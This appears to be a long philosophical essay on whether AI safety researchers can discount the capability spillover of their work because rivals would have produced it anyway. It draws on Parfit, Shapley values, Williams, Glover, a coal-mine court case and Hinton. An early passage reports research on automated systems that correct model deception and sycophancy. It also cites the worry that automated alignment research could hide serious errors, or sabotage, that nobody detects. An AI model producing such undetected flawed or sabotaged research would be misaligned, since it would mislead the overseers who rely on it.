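AI systems may soon make some safety findings much easier to replace. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), a paper from the Anthropic Fellows Program, tested systems that propose training methods and data to correct ten faults in a language model, including deception. Public benchmarks for these faults already existed. The systems had to improve several safety scores at once while largely preserving the model's general ability.

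The best automated methods reduced the faults significantly. They also worked on a held-out benchmark, in simulated conversations designed to bring out bad behaviour, and on models up to 4.7 times larger than the one the systems had practised on. Twenty-eight experienced researchers had up to eight hours each to devise a method for the same benchmarks, and their methods did worse than the best automated ones. Giving the systems the researchers' ideas as a starting point did not help.

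The comparison is somewhat unfair to the human researchers, who had a working day and one attempt, while the automated results are the best of those the systems produced. Still, the work is directly relevant to r_B. Sycophancy, which looked like a problem that companies had little reason to solve, is among the failures the paper describes as already measurable. If a company can have an AI system work on such a problem for the price of some computing time, it needs much less reason to do so, and a human team's solution may bring the benefit forward by only a few months.

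The systems relied on people to decide which failures mattered and to build the benchmarks. A team that invents a good test for a neglected problem may therefore become less replaceable, at least for a while, because the test allows everyone else to automate the search for a remedy.

Some safety work has no good test. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that alignment research includes many vague tasks that are hard to supervise, so automated research could look convincing but contain serious errors that neither people nor AI systems notice. This could happen even if the systems were not attempting sabotage. Developers would then release a dangerous model believing they had made it safe, whereas they would know if the research had simply failed to produce a solution.

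Automation should raise r_C as well. Epoch AI expects companies with the most computing power to use their best models to speed up their own research, though in April 2026 it thought the gains were perhaps noticeable but not yet game-changing. Many capability gains are easy to check by testing whether the model solves more problems. When safety work is hard to check, an automated replacement might have no value, or do harm if people trust it and stop looking. Suppose a human team produces a sound result with a benefit of 10, and there is a 0.9 chance that automated researchers would otherwise have produced a flawed one that did 2 units of harm. Then s_B is −0.2 and r_B is 0.9 × −0.2 = −0.18, so the team's work is worth 11.8, compared with 10 if nobody would have replaced it.

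## Counting by groups and shares

Each of the two teams behind sparse autoencoders made little difference on its own, and the two differences add up to almost nothing, yet the field got the method from these teams. Perhaps the mistake is to count one team's difference at a time. If so, the safety team is already wrong to ask what its own paper changed, whether or not it discounts harm and benefit equally.

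An outcome is overdetermined when several people each do enough to bring it about, so that none of them could have prevented it alone. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, describes the problem this creates for consequentialism, the view that acts should be judged by their results. An act can seem wrong because the results are bad when enough people do it, but a consequentialist can't condemn it if the single act makes no difference.

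### What a group does together

The best-known treatment is in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), by the philosopher Derek Parfit. He first rejected dividing an outcome equally among the people who produced it. Suppose a hundred people will die unless four rescuers work together, and one of the four could instead save fifty other people alone. Her share of the joint rescue is only twenty-five lives, so under a rule of equal shares she should save the fifty, and fifty more people would die than if she had joined the others. Parfit proposed instead that an act benefits or harms people only if they end up better or worse off than they would otherwise have been. On this view, if I can save either one person's life or another person's arm, and someone else is certain to save the life, I should save the arm. The safety team reasons in the same way about its spillover.

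But Parfit also described a case in which X and Y shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot alone would have killed him. Neither made him worse off, given what the other did. Parfit thought it absurd to conclude that neither acted wrongly. He proposed that an act can be wrong, even if it harms no one by itself, when it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm. The people responsible are the smallest group that would have prevented the harm if all its members had acted differently. This excludes bystanders, since adding a stranger to X and Y makes the group larger than it needs to be.

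Under Parfit's proposal, if two safety teams publish the same commercially useful method on the same day, neither can excuse itself on the grounds that the other published it too. The proposal also covers benefits, so each team may have a reason to publish if the two together do good. But Parfit held that nobody has a moral reason to join a group that she believes is already too large, or would be if she joined. A group is too large if it could lose a member without reducing the benefit. His example is a water cart for thirsty, wounded men that is already full when one more person arrives with a pint.

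Parfit stated this limit only for benefits. Taken literally, it means that a team has no reason to add to a benefit if it knows another team will provide it anyway by publishing the same method. But publishing may still be wrong if the two papers together do harm. This asymmetry between harm and benefit is the opposite of the one the team needs.

The proposal also fits the usual case of replaceability badly, because a rival who reads the team's paper normally drops the project, as if Y had lowered his gun on hearing X fire. The team alone isn't a large enough group, since the rival would have published if the team hadn't. But including the rival in the group means blaming it for harm done by a paper it didn't write.

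Petersson (2004), in *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics*, raises a more basic objection. Parfit assumed that if the pair of shots had not occurred, neither shot would have. But the pair would also not have occurred if only one man had fired. That scenario is closer to what actually happened, and the victim would still have died in it, so by Parfit's own test it is unclear whether the pair harmed him. Petersson also discusses Frank Jackson's objection that if X holds his fire, Y does all the killing, and a consequentialist has no reason to care who does it.

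Petersson suggests that anyone who still wants to condemn X and Y should look at what each shot tended to cause, since each started a process that would have killed the man on its own. Petersson does not claim that this is the correct moral view. The same reasoning could apply to the collapse of the cod stock off Newfoundland, where a fisherman might truthfully say that the cod would have disappeared just as fast without his catch. The consistency objection applies again to the safety team. If their paper's tendency to cause harm counts against it regardless of what rivals would have done, its tendency to do good should count in its favour on the same terms. *Overdetermination and Obligation* also rejects Parfit's proposal, but looks instead to the intentions of the people who act.

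Parfit changed his mind in *What We Together Do* (1988), an unfinished draft, where he wrote that "the mistake was mine" and that we never need to appeal to what a group does together. In most real cases a person can't be certain what others will do, so her act has some chance of making a difference, and she should count that chance. He treated whether the group acted well as a separate question. When I decide what to do, your act is part of my circumstances, but when we ask what we should do together, it isn't. Two teams could each be right to publish, given what the other was doing, and still have done worse together than they could have. A single team is therefore back to applying the ordinary discount to both harm and benefit.

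### The Shapley value

A more precise way to share out an outcome comes from the game theorist Lloyd Shapley. Imagine the participants joining a project one at a time, and note how much each adds to the total on joining. The amount may depend on who is already there, so repeat this for every possible order. A participant's Shapley value is the average of what they add. If v(S) is the value that a group S would produce without anyone else, and there are n participants, the Shapley value of participant i is

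φᵢ = (1/n!) × Σ [v(those before i, plus i) − v(those before i)],

where the sum covers all n! orders.

Sempere (2019) argued in *Shapley values* that people trying to do good should use the Shapley value instead of individual counterfactual impact. Newton and Leibniz invented calculus at about the same time, so the counterfactual impact of each was zero, while the Shapley value gives each of them half the credit. Sempere also imagined ten people who each copy and release GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, with the first release doing all the damage. Each of them can say that the other nine would have caused the damage anyway, but if the damage is 10 million units, the Shapley value assigns 1 million to each.

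The measure is appealing because the shares always add up to the total, equivalent participants get equal shares, and someone who never adds anything gets nothing. The shares from two separate effects can also be added together, so we can calculate benefit and harm separately and subtract one from the other.

Suppose a method has a benefit of 10 and a harm of 6, and either of two teams could have found it. Whichever team comes first in the order adds the whole benefit, and the other adds nothing. Averaged over the two orders, each team adds 5 in benefit and, by the same reasoning, 3 in harm, for a net value of 5 − 3 = 2. With n possible finders, each comes first in 1/n of the orders and gets 1/n of the effect. The table compares these shares with individual counterfactuals, assuming that anyone who could have produced an effect would certainly have done so if the others had not.

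| Who could produce the benefit of 10 | Who could produce the harm of 6 | Team's counterfactual impact | Team's Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The team and one rival | The team and the same rival | 0 | 5 − 3 = 2 |
| The team only | The team and two others | 10 | 10 − 2 = 8 |
| The team and two others | The team only | −6 | 3.3 − 6 = −2.7 |

The same rule applies to benefit and harm, so the measure meets the weak form of the consistency objection. It can still discount one more than the other when more people could have produced it. If a single finding produces both benefit B and harm C, and there are n possible finders, the team's value is (B − C)/n, which has the same sign as B − C.

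Shapley values also weaken a defence that relies on the harm being slightly more replaceable than the benefit. If a single rival would have produced a share p of an effect, the team adds the whole effect when it comes first and 1 − p of it when it comes second. The average is 1 − p/2, so the discount for replaceability is p/2 instead of p. The earlier project, with benefit B = 10 and harm C = 15, was worth +0.5 by individual counterfactuals when others would have produced 80 per cent of the benefit and 90 per cent of the harm. If those others are a single rival, the discounts fall to 0.4 and 0.45, and the project is worth 6 − 8.25 = −2.25, so the team's defence fails.

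The result also depends on who counts as a participant. Sempere calculated that if an organisation has three equally good applicants for a post worth 100, the organisation gets 75 and each applicant gets 8.33, because nothing happens without the organisation, while any one applicant will do. A company that turns a method into a product may be in a similar position. Suppose the harm of 6 in the second row of the table also requires one particular company to adopt the method. The company then gets 4.5 of the harm and each of the three possible finders gets 0.5, which raises the team's value from 8 to 9.5. But if the benefit also depends on that company, the team has to count the company there too, which halves the team's share of the benefit and lowers its value to 5 − 0.5 = 4.5.

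Splitting one participant into several can change how much credit the others get. In Sempere's example of a charity that reminds people to get vaccinated, the charity gets credit for 250,000 vaccinations if the government is one participant, but only about 45,000 if it is ten agencies that are all necessary. It is often not obvious what counts as one participant. A laboratory might be one, or its safety and product teams might be two.

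### Whether shares can guide a decision

Sempere's practical argument is that people who each maximise their own counterfactual impact can do badly together. He imagines twenty people who can either join a project that needs all of them and is worth 100, or work alone on projects worth 10 each. Each person's counterfactual impact in the joint project is 100, so they all join and produce 100 in total. Each person's Shapley value in the joint project is 5, so people who maximised Shapley value would work alone and produce 200 in total.

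*Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* (2026), a blog post that defends Parfit's original criticism of shares, discusses a similar example in which the right choice depends on what the others would do. If one person's refusal would lead the other nineteen to work alone as well, refusing is worth 200 and joining is worth 100. If the nineteen will stay either way, joining is worth 100 and refusing is worth 10. In that case, someone who refused because her share was only 5 would do 90 less good.

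Shares can mislead a safety team in the same way. Suppose a rival is certain to publish the method, which has a benefit of 10 and a harm of 6, for a net value of 4. The team could publish it too, for an equal share of 2, or do another project worth 1 that nobody else would do. Comparing shares favors publishing, but the total value would then be 4, whereas it would be 5 if the team did the other project.

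A defender can reply that this misuses the Shapley value, because it leaves out how the team's choice changes the joint total. Either team working alone would produce 4. If both publish the same method, the total is 4 and each gets 2. If one publishes and the other does the small project, the total is 5 and each gets 2.5, so the team should do the small project. With two teams, as long as what each could produce alone stays the same, each gets half of any increase in the joint total, so the choice that produces more in total also gives the team a larger share.

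This reply answers the objection to the Shapley value but makes the value less useful as a guide. To work out its shares, the team must first know that one choice leads to a total of 5 and the other to 4, and it can decide from those totals alone. A reader of *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* made the related point that dividing credit fairly and deciding what to do are different tasks. A prize committee or a funder looking back at who deserves support may want shares that add up to the total, but a team choosing its next project needs to know what will be different if it does the work.

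Shares are a better guide when the other people have not yet decided. The forum post *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* recommends the Shapley value for cooperative settings because careless counterfactual reasoning can lead people to overcount or undercount their contributions. Suppose two teams have the method, with B = 10 and C = 15, and each would gain 0.5 of other good by publishing, perhaps because a paper would bring in funding for better work. If each assumes the other will publish, both do, and the total is −5 + 1 = −4. By shares, publishing is worth −2.5 + 0.5 = −2 to each, so both hold back and the total is 0. But if one team has already sent its paper out, the other loses 0.5 by holding back and prevents no harm. A team that relies on replaceability should therefore find out whether its rival's decision is still open and, if it is, talk to the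 rival.

### When researchers reason alike

A whole community may face the same decision as those two teams without anyone noticing, because each team treats the others' choices as fixed. Parfit noted in 1984 that it matters whether a single act makes a difference partly because "others may think like me". He also claimed that someone may do the best act available to her and still not do what she ought. In his view, she should have asked whether she belonged to a group that could have done better, and whether she could have persuaded it to. The commenter who argued with Christiano about RLHF had a similar worry about replacements who were open to the same safety arguments.

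Suppose ten safety teams are working on the project with B = 10 and C = 15, and if any one of them stopped, the others would certainly finish it. Individually, each team has a counterfactual impact of zero. If all ten stopped, however, only companies outside the safety community would be left. Suppose those companies would produce 20 per cent of the benefit and 30 per cent of the harm. The ten teams together are then responsible for a benefit of 8 and a harm of 10.5, a net value of −2.5.

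The same test applies to the community's benefit, which may be harder to replace than the harm. If the companies would have produced 70 per cent of the harm without the community, rather than 30 per cent, the community is responsible for a harm of only 4.5, and the net value is +3.5. The incentive asymmetry also applies to safety research as a whole, probably more strongly than to a single team. A safety team's closest rivals are often other safety teams, and if all of them were removed, mostly people who want the commercial effect would remain.

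The benefit and harm of safety research should be measured against the same alternative. A defender may instead count the benefit for the whole community and the harm for one team, arguing that hardly anyone would do this work without safety researchers and that any particular paper's spillover would have happened anyway. Both claims may be true, but the first is about removing the whole community and the second is about removing one team. In the example, combining them gives a benefit of 8 and a harm of 0, and the net value of +8 is wrong for both one team and all ten. A critic makes the same mistake in reverse by blaming one paper for the whole community's spillover and then calling its benefit replaceable.

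The right choice for one team is less clear when the community's net value is −2.5. If the team has some influence over the others, it can count that as an ordinary effect of its choice. A 5 per cent chance that the other nine would follow its example is worth 0.05 × 2.5 = 0.125, so holding back is worthwhile if the team loses less than that by doing so. A well-known team may have more influence, especially if it explains its reasons in public.

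The case is harder when the team has no influence on the others, but they reason so similarly that they will probably reach the same conclusion. Evidential decision theorists would count this similarity, because the team's choice is evidence of what the others will choose. Causal decision theorists would count only what the choice causes. The later Parfit, who treated other people's acts as part of one's circumstances, seems closer to the causal view. On either view, the team has to treat benefit and harm alike. If its decision to hold back is evidence that nine other teams will also hold back, it is evidence that the world will lose the benefit of their work as well as avoid its spillover.

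A positive result for the community also doesn't give every team a reason to take part. The net value of +3.5 averages 0.35 per team, but the tenth team adds nothing. Parfit made this point against shares in his 1988 draft, where he thought them acceptable only if each act adds as much as the average. When an extra act adds more or less than the average, people should go by what it adds. Unlike any single team, a funder that supports all ten can change what the whole group does. It would lose the full 3.5 by ending all ten grants, but could move several of the teams to neglected problems and lose nothing.

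## Whether harm may be discounted at all

Every calculation so far, whether for one team or for ten, leaves out harm that others would have caused. Many people reject that step because they think a person who does harm is responsible for all of it, even if it would have happened anyway. If they are right, the safety team must count its spillover in full, however close its rivals were.

### George and the weapons laboratory

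The best-known example comes from Bernard Williams's *A critique of utilitarianism* (1973). George, who has just finished a doctorate in chemistry, is struggling to find a job. His poor health limits the work he can do, and his wife has to work, which is hard on their small children. An older chemist says he can get George a decently paid post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George is opposed to such weapons. The older man isn't keen on them either, but he points out that the laboratory will carry on without George, and that the post would go to a rival with no such scruples, who would pursue the work with more enthusiasm.

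If George would do 10 units of harm in the post and the rival would do 12, the discount on George's harm is 1.2, and George reduces the total harm by 2 if he takes the post. His family would also be better off. Williams thought utilitarianism, which judges acts by how much they add to overall well-being, requires George to accept, and he saw this as a fault in the theory. People build their lives around projects and commitments, and George's opposition to these weapons is one of his. Williams argued that someone who treats such convictions as mere feelings, to be weighed against other harms and benefits, loses his integrity.

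Williams was not defending an absolute ban. In his other example, soldiers in a South American town are about to shoot twenty captives, and they offer to free nineteen if a visitor named Jim shoots the other. Williams claimed only that it isn't obvious that Jim should accept. His argument supports giving some weight to a person's own part in a harm, but it doesn't establish how much.

### Glover's answer

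Jonathan Glover's *It makes no difference whether or not I do it* (1975) examined the same excuse, given by a scientist who works on chemical and biological weapons. Glover noted that contract killers and gas-chamber guards could use it too, since somebody would always take those jobs. This amounts to saying that the excuse proves too much. But he thought that anyone who judges acts by their consequences would find it very hard to refute.

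Glover first dealt with a weaker excuse, that one person's act makes very little difference. A hundred armed bandits raid a village, and each eats one villager's lunch. A week later they return with moral doubts, so each bandit instead takes a single bean from every bowl. No villager could notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit thinks he has done no harm, but the villagers go as hungry as before. Glover concluded that a hundredth of a noticeable harm counts as a hundredth of that harm, not as zero. By this principle, a safety team can't dismiss its spillover as tiny compared with the rest of AI progress.

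The principle doesn't refute the weapons scientist's argument, because his refusal would leave the total harm unchanged. Glover didn't think it helped to ask what would happen if everyone did the same. Fully described, the scientist's act is taking a weapons job that an equally qualified person would otherwise take. If everyone in that position did so, the outcome would be no worse.

Glover found a better answer in the side effects. A scientist who refuses a job in weapons research can look for more useful research, whereas the person who gets the job instead probably wasn't choosing work for its usefulness. Refusing may also make weapons research slightly less respectable among the scientist's colleagues, and he can campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. If he takes the job and deliberately works slowly, years of pretence may make him dishonest in other parts of his life.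 A consequentialist can count these effects even when the direct harm is fully discounted. Glover admitted that they aren't always enough to justify refusing, since an unknown scientist with a large family and no other prospects might do more good by taking the job.

Glover used the term "spirals" for side effects that reinforce themselves. In a run on a currency, for example, each person who stops buying it makes others less confident, so fewer people buy it. Similarly, if a respected safety team publishes a commercially valuable method, other safety teams may become more willing to publish such methods. A company that published the same method would influence them much less, so this part of the harm is less replaceable than the method itself.

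Glover named the view that "it must not be me who does it" after the novelist Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn, who said in his Nobel lecture that a brave person would take no part in lies even if lies came to rule the world. Glover's main objection was that other people may suffer so that one person can avoid doing harm himself, as when nineteen captives who could have been saved die because Jim refuses to shoot one. He also doubted that revulsion is a reliable guide, since an atheist brought up to attend church may still feel guilty about staying in bed on Sunday. He thought we confuse admiring people with agreeing with what they do. Someone who could not bring himself to shoot would show a fine trait of character but might still have made the wrong decision. Solzhenitsyn's own defiance was easier for a consequentialist to praise because, as Glover wrote, "acts of moral independence help to create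 a climate where social pressures are less".

### Doing harm and failing to benefit

Glover also objected that the Solzhenitsyn principle depends on a moral difference between acts and omissions, which he doubted. Most people accept some such difference. They think it is worse to steal a hundred pounds from a stranger than to keep a hundred pounds of one's own that the stranger could have used, because the thief does harm while the other person only fails to provide a benefit.

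Replaceability seems to matter differently in the two cases. If a child is drowning and a lifeguard is about to reach her, I have little reason to jump in, because she doesn't need me. But if someone else is about to push the child into the water, that gives me no permission to push her first. On this view we should count a benefit only if it would not have happened otherwise, and count a harm in full. The value of a piece of safety research becomes

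(1 − r_B)B − C.

Counting the harm in full breaks the link between benefit and harm that the consistency objection relies on, but this weakens the safety team's case. The project with B = 10 and C = 4 was worth +1.2 when both were discounted by 0.8, but it is worth 2 − 4 = −2 when only the benefit is discounted. Evidence that a rival was certain to cause the same spillover doesn't help the team, because r_C no longer appears in the formula. Evidence that a rival would have supplied the benefit still counts against the team. The project has a positive value only if r_B is below 1 − C/B, which is 0.6 here, and no value of r_B is low enough if C is 15.

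Parfit's early view of groups also treated harms and benefits differently. It excused a person from joining in a benefit that others would provide, but it did not excuse joining in a harm. This asymmetry needs a defence. Ted Honderich, in *Terrorism and Moral Philosophy (2)*, asks separately whether every act differs morally from the matching omission and whether some do. Someone who wants to count spillovers in full needs only the weaker claim, that some do, but must show that publishing is one of those acts.

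The meaning of "harm" is a further difficulty. Parfit's definition compares how people fare with how they would otherwise have fared. By that definition, George harms nobody when he takes the job, and a fully replaceable spillover isn't a harm either. Defenders of the asymmetry therefore have to say that a person can do harm by causing a bad outcome even when someone else would otherwise have caused it. This is plausible for Parfit's two gunmen, but less clear for a research paper, whose effects reach people only after years of work by others.

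### Whether a spillover counts as doing harm

George's laboratory exists to make weapons, whereas a safety team is not trying to produce capability gains. Many moral philosophers think it is worse to cause harm as an aim, or as a means to an aim, than as a foreseen side effect. A terrorist who bombs civilians to spread fear needs them to die for his plan to work. An army that bombs an arms factory may foresee that civilians nearby will die, but its plan would still succeed if they all escaped.

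The same test separates different kinds of safety work. If a method for detecting deception happens to reveal a way to train models more cheaply, the team could achieve its goal without the saving, so the spillover is a side effect. A team that makes models more capable to study the dangers this creates is using the capability gain as a means. Some cases lie in between, as when a team hopes companies will adopt its safety method because the method also makes their products more useful. That team needs the improvement to attract companies, but it doesn't need them to spend the profits on larger models.

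People who think side effects are easier to justify than intended harm still usually require that the benefit be large enough to justify the harm and that the person try to avoid it. An army that could bomb the factory at night, when the streets are empty, should do so. Similarly, a safety team should check whether it could leave out the details that only help companies train models, or show the method to other safety researchers first.

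The spillover is also uncertain. A surgeon who operates for thirty years will almost certainly injure someone by mistake, but we don't treat her as if she had meant to. If any risk of harm were forbidden, nobody could drive a car or publish anything. A team with a 10 per cent chance of causing 40 units of harm may therefore count an expected harm of 4. Someone who thinks harm counts in full can accept this discount for uncertainty, but would not reduce the 4 further for replaceability, even if a rival might have taken the same risk.

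Finally, a safety paper does harm only if companies choose to use the method and build dangerous systems. Their choice probably lessens the team's responsibility, particularly if they ignore its warnings. The same could be true of a country that sells weapons to a brutal government, Glover's other example, but few people would excuse the seller completely. The companies' choice also excuses the team less if it was predictable, for example if the team knew that every large company would use its method to sell more powerful models.

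These differences mean that the ban on doing harm applies less strongly to the safety team than to George. But they don't depend on replaceability, since harm can be unintended, uncertain and partly other people's responsibility even if nobody else was close to the finding.

### Advice on harmful jobs

80,000 Hours' *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job* (2017) combines several of these ideas in career advice. By default, it advises against taking a job that directly causes significant harm, even for the sake of a greater good. Some of its reasons apply even if someone else would take the job. Taking it may damage the person's character and reputation, as Todd had mentioned. It may also discredit a movement they belong to and make harmful work more acceptable to people who won't try to do any good with it. These effects resemble Glover's side effects.

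80,000 Hours also warns that people overestimate benefits, especially when they stand to gain money or influence. It adds that nobody should be completely confident that only consequences matter, and cites a survey in which 23.6 per cent of 931 philosophers accepted or leaned towards consequentialism. There is often a less harmful option that is almost as good.

The advice still allows exceptions. From a rough reading of the philosophical literature, 80,000 Hours concludes that many people think a harm can be justified by a benefit about 100 times larger. The figure might be 10 for someone close to consequentialism and over 1,000 for someone far from it. If the harm is only a side effect, a benefit two to five times larger may be enough. 80,000 Hours' step-by-step test specifies "counterfactual" benefits but doesn't use that word for harms, which is close to discounting benefits for replaceability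 while counting harms in full.

However, 80,000 Hours doesn't apply that asymmetry strictly. Its main example is someone who earns $200,000 a year in finance and gives $50,000 to a malaria charity. It values the donation as highly as giving $4 million to random Americans, and puts the harm from the job at about $70,000 a year. It thinks the harm figure is probably too high, partly because it doesn't fully account for replaceability. So 80,000 Hours lets replaceability reduce a harm, but not to zero. Even though the benefit is more than 50 times the harm, it also asks whether the work uses harm as a means, whether the people affected consented, and whether the work exploits anyone or is unjust.

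A safety paper would get a mixed result from this test. Its spillover is usually a side effect, so a ratio of two to five might be enough. But the public has not consented to faster AI progress, and 80,000 Hours says that a lack of consent is usually a reason not to go ahead when the ratio is below 100. Consent may be too much to ask here, since no one could get it from everyone a new technology affects. The people who bear the risk of the spillover are also largely the people the safety method protects, so publishing the paper doesn't sacrifice one group for another, as a weapons laboratory's work might. Still, if they would have had the protection anyway, they gain little from this paper in return for the risk.

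### The coal mine at Rocky Hill

A court considered the same reasoning in a dispute over a coal mine. In *Gloucester Resources Limited v Minister for Planning* (2019), a company appealed to the Land and Environment Court of New South Wales after the state refused to let it dig 21 million tonnes of coal over sixteen years from an open pit near the town of Gloucester. As the barrister Josie Walker (2019) explained in a talk on the case, the appeal was about the merits of the mine. The chief judge, Brian Preston, therefore had to decide for himself whether to allow the mine, not merely whether officials had followed the law.

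The mine would have caused emissions equivalent to at least 37.8 million tonnes of carbon dioxide, including at least 36 million from customers burning the coal, mainly to make steel. The company argued that the court shouldn't count the customers' emissions and that, in any case, the emissions would occur whether or not the mine went ahead. It said that steelmakers had few substitutes for this kind of coal, and that if Australian mines didn't supply it, investors would open mines in countries such as India and Indonesia. Emissions might even rise, it argued, because Australian mines operated to higher standards. The older chemist makes the same kind of argument to George when he says that a keener rival will take the job if George refuses it.

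Preston rejected the argument mainly because the company had not proved it. Experts on both sides agreed that existing and approved Australian mines could meet the demand, so production was unlikely to move to countries with lower standards. India and Indonesia might refuse new mines, perhaps following Australia's example. The company had produced no evidence on prices or other sources of supply. Preston cited an American appeal court that had called it irrational to assume that other mines would replace every lost tonne, because that assumption ignores supply and demand. The legal commentary *Wrong place, wrong time* (AUSPUBLAW, 2019) said that his review of the expert evidence allowed him to dismiss the substitution defence.

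Preston then gave a reason that did not depend on the evidence. If a mine would cause an unacceptable impact, the chance that another mine would cause the same impact doesn't make it acceptable, because the impact "remains unacceptable regardless of where it is caused". This resembles the moral view that harm counts in full. But it assumes that the court has already found the impact unacceptable, and a defender of replaceability would say that this finding depends on what would otherwise happen. Preston also contrasted a definite mine with a hypothetical alternative, but a safety team's spillover may be as hypothetical as its rival's.

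Preston also discounted one of the mine's benefits for replaceability but refused to discount its emissions. The company said the world needed its coal for steel. Preston replied that other Australian mines could supply the coal, so the mine's contribution to steelmaking did not justify its emissions. But burning the other mines' coal would produce emissions too. A consequentialist would say that if those mines replaced every tonne, refusing the mine would prevent no emissions, yet Preston held that it would prevent a meaningful amount.

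Supply and demand can partly reconcile the two claims. Without the mine, coal becomes slightly more expensive, so other mines produce more and customers use less. If the elasticities are 1 for supply and 0.25 for demand, as in the earlier example of jobs in AI safety, each tonne the mine doesn't produce reduces the total burned by 0.2 of a tonne. Refusing the mine would then prevent about 7.6 million of the 37.8 million tonnes of emissions. That is still a meaningful amount, but by the same calculation the world would lose a fifth of the mine's contribution to steelmaking.

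Preston relied partly on an earlier ruling about a dam when he considered the customers' emissions. In that case, the court had counted the effects of cotton farming downstream. The ruling covered consequences that a developer could reasonably be taken to have in mind, even those it did not control. If we judged safety research by the same standard, a team could not leave out a spillover just because companies would choose to exploit the team's method.

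The case has limited force as a moral precedent. Preston was applying planning law, and he held that the mine's planning, visual and social impacts were enough to refuse it, with its emissions a further reason. His reasoning on climate change has had some influence. According to Environmental Law Australia, a state commission used similar reasoning when it rejected another large mine, the Bylong Coal Project, in September 2019. A planning authority also has more power than a research team, because it can reject the next mine too and can expect other governments to notice. The judgment's treatment of evidence is easier to apply to safety research. Preston expected the company to show that other mines would replace its coal, and safety teams seldom offer comparable evidence about their rivals.

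### Deciding whether to publish

The table applies the two ways of counting harm to three papers. The second and third use figures from earlier examples.

| Paper | Discount on benefit | Discount on harm | Harm discounted | Harm in full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B = 10, C = 3 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 8 − 0.3 = 7.7 | 8 − 3 = 5 |
| B = 10, C = 4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 2 − 0.8 = 1.2 | 2 − 4 = −2 |
| B = 10, C = 15 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 | 2 − 15 = −13 |

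A consequentialist who trusted these figures would publish all three papers, unless the side effects or a better use of her time outweighed the benefit. She would have good reason to hesitate over the third, because its two discounts are so close, and to ask whether publishing it would encourage other teams to release worse methods.

A researcher who counts harm in full would publish only the first paper. She would see withholding the other two as failing to provide a benefit that others would mostly provide anyway. She should spend her effort on finding out how replaceable the benefit is, because learning whether rivals would cause the harm anyway cannot change her decision.

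If she thinks foreseen harm is permissible only when the benefit is several times larger, whether she may publish the first paper depends on the multiple she requires. Its counterfactual benefit of 8 is about 2.7 times its harm, which passes a threshold of two but fails a threshold of five. If she could reduce the harm to 1.6 by leaving out some training details, without losing any of the benefit, the paper would pass both. On this view, it may be right to publish a paper cautiously even when it would be wrong to publish it in full.

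Another researcher may hold that companies are entirely responsible for what they do with a published method. She could publish all three papers without appealing to replaceability, because her defence would be the same if no rival had ever worked on the problem. But she would need to explain why it doesn't matter that she could predict what the companies would do.

Williams's view provides no calculation. A researcher who entered the field to prevent an AI catastrophe might refuse to publish a method that speeds up the race towards one, as George might refuse the weapons job. But the same commitment gives her a reason to publish, since the method is supposed to protect people from AI. George has no such conflict, because his opposition to chemical weapons gives him no reason to make them. If she withholds the first paper only to avoid contributing to harm herself, Glover's objection applies,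 and other people lose a benefit of 8 that they were unlikely to get from anyone else.

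## The capabilities researcher's defence

People who build AI also say that someone else would do it if they didn't. Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies today's AI systems, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers. He told the New York Times that a part of him regretted his life's work, but that he consoled himself "with the normal excuse: If I hadn’t done it, somebody else would have" (Metz, 2023, *‘The godfather of AI’ leaves Google and warns of danger ahead*).

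Hinton gave the Spectator a fuller answer the same week in *The godfather of AI* (Lazarus, 2023). He said he didn't really have regrets and called the same thought "the standard excuse". He added that until very recently the benefits of AI had looked great and certain, and the risks distant and uncertain. This last point doesn't depend on replaceability, because if B looked much larger than C when he chose his research, the choice was reasonable whether or not anyone else would have made it.

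Hinton's own career fits the excuse badly. He took up neural networks as a student in 1972, when few researchers believed in them, and kept working on them through the 1980s after most of the industry had given up. If he had stopped, somebody else would probably have made them work eventually, but perhaps years later, because so few people were trying. He also didn't apply the excuse to everything. In the 1980s he left an American university for Canada because he was reluctant to take Pentagon funding, although the Pentagon could presumably have funded someone else.

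### The engineer and the safety team

An ordinary engineer at a large AI company has a better claim to the excuse. Suppose she works on making training cheaper and thinks that AI might cause a catastrophe. She could defend her job like this:

1. If she left, the company would hire someone about as good, and its rivals would find the same savings at about the same time.
2. She is responsible only for the difference she makes.
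3. So her work adds very little to the danger.
4. The job lets her do some good that her replacement would not do.
5. That good outweighs the little she adds to the danger, so she may take the job.

The safety team defends its paper with an argument of the same structure, claiming that the safety benefit outweighs the remaining harm.

Both defences depend on the second step, so a safety team that uses it to excuse the capabilities spillover from its own work can't consistently reject it when the capabilities engineer uses it. Someone who counts harm in full even if it would have happened anyway, as a critic of George's job at the weapons laboratory might, would reject both defences.

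The first step is harder to deny in the engineer's case than in the team's. The team's main reason for thinking its spillover replaceable is that companies pay many people to look for capability gains, and the engineer is one of those people. In the earlier model with forty commercial groups, the team could discount its harm by about 87 per cent. If the engineer's group is one of the forty, thirty-nine others remain, so she can discount her harm by about 86 per cent. A team that relies on the number of capabilities researchers has therefore almost conceded her first step.

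So anyone who accepts the team's discount on spillovers must also discount the harm of a typical capabilities job by about as much. They don't have to accept the capabilities researcher's conclusion, because it also depends on how much harm remains after the discount and what she can weigh against it.

Safety researchers usually say that their case differs in intention, the size of the capability contribution, or an offsetting benefit. Intention has no direct effect on B, C or r_C. Rivals are just as close to finding a training method whether its discoverer wanted cheaper models or was studying deception. Intention does matter to people who think it is worse to cause harm as a means than as a side effect. A researcher who regrets a capability gain may also be more willing to keep it private, which would reduce C.

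The size of a contribution mainly affects C. If the engineer's work does 100 units of harm, the team's spillover does 10 and the discount is 0.9 for both, the discount leaves 10 units for her and 1 for the team. A very large contribution can also suggest a lower r_C, since a company may be unable to replace its most exceptional researchers. But large gains that everyone can foresee attract many rivals, so size alone is a poor guide to r_C.

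The offsetting benefit affects only B and r_B, and it accounts for most of the difference between the two cases. If the team's safety benefit is 10 and others would have produced a fifth of it, the team has 8 units to offset its remaining harm of 1. The engineer needs more than 10 units of good that others would not have done. A safety researcher who wants to criticise her should ask where that good will come from, rather than simply call her excuse a bad one, because he relies on the same excuse.

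### What the engineer can count as a benefit

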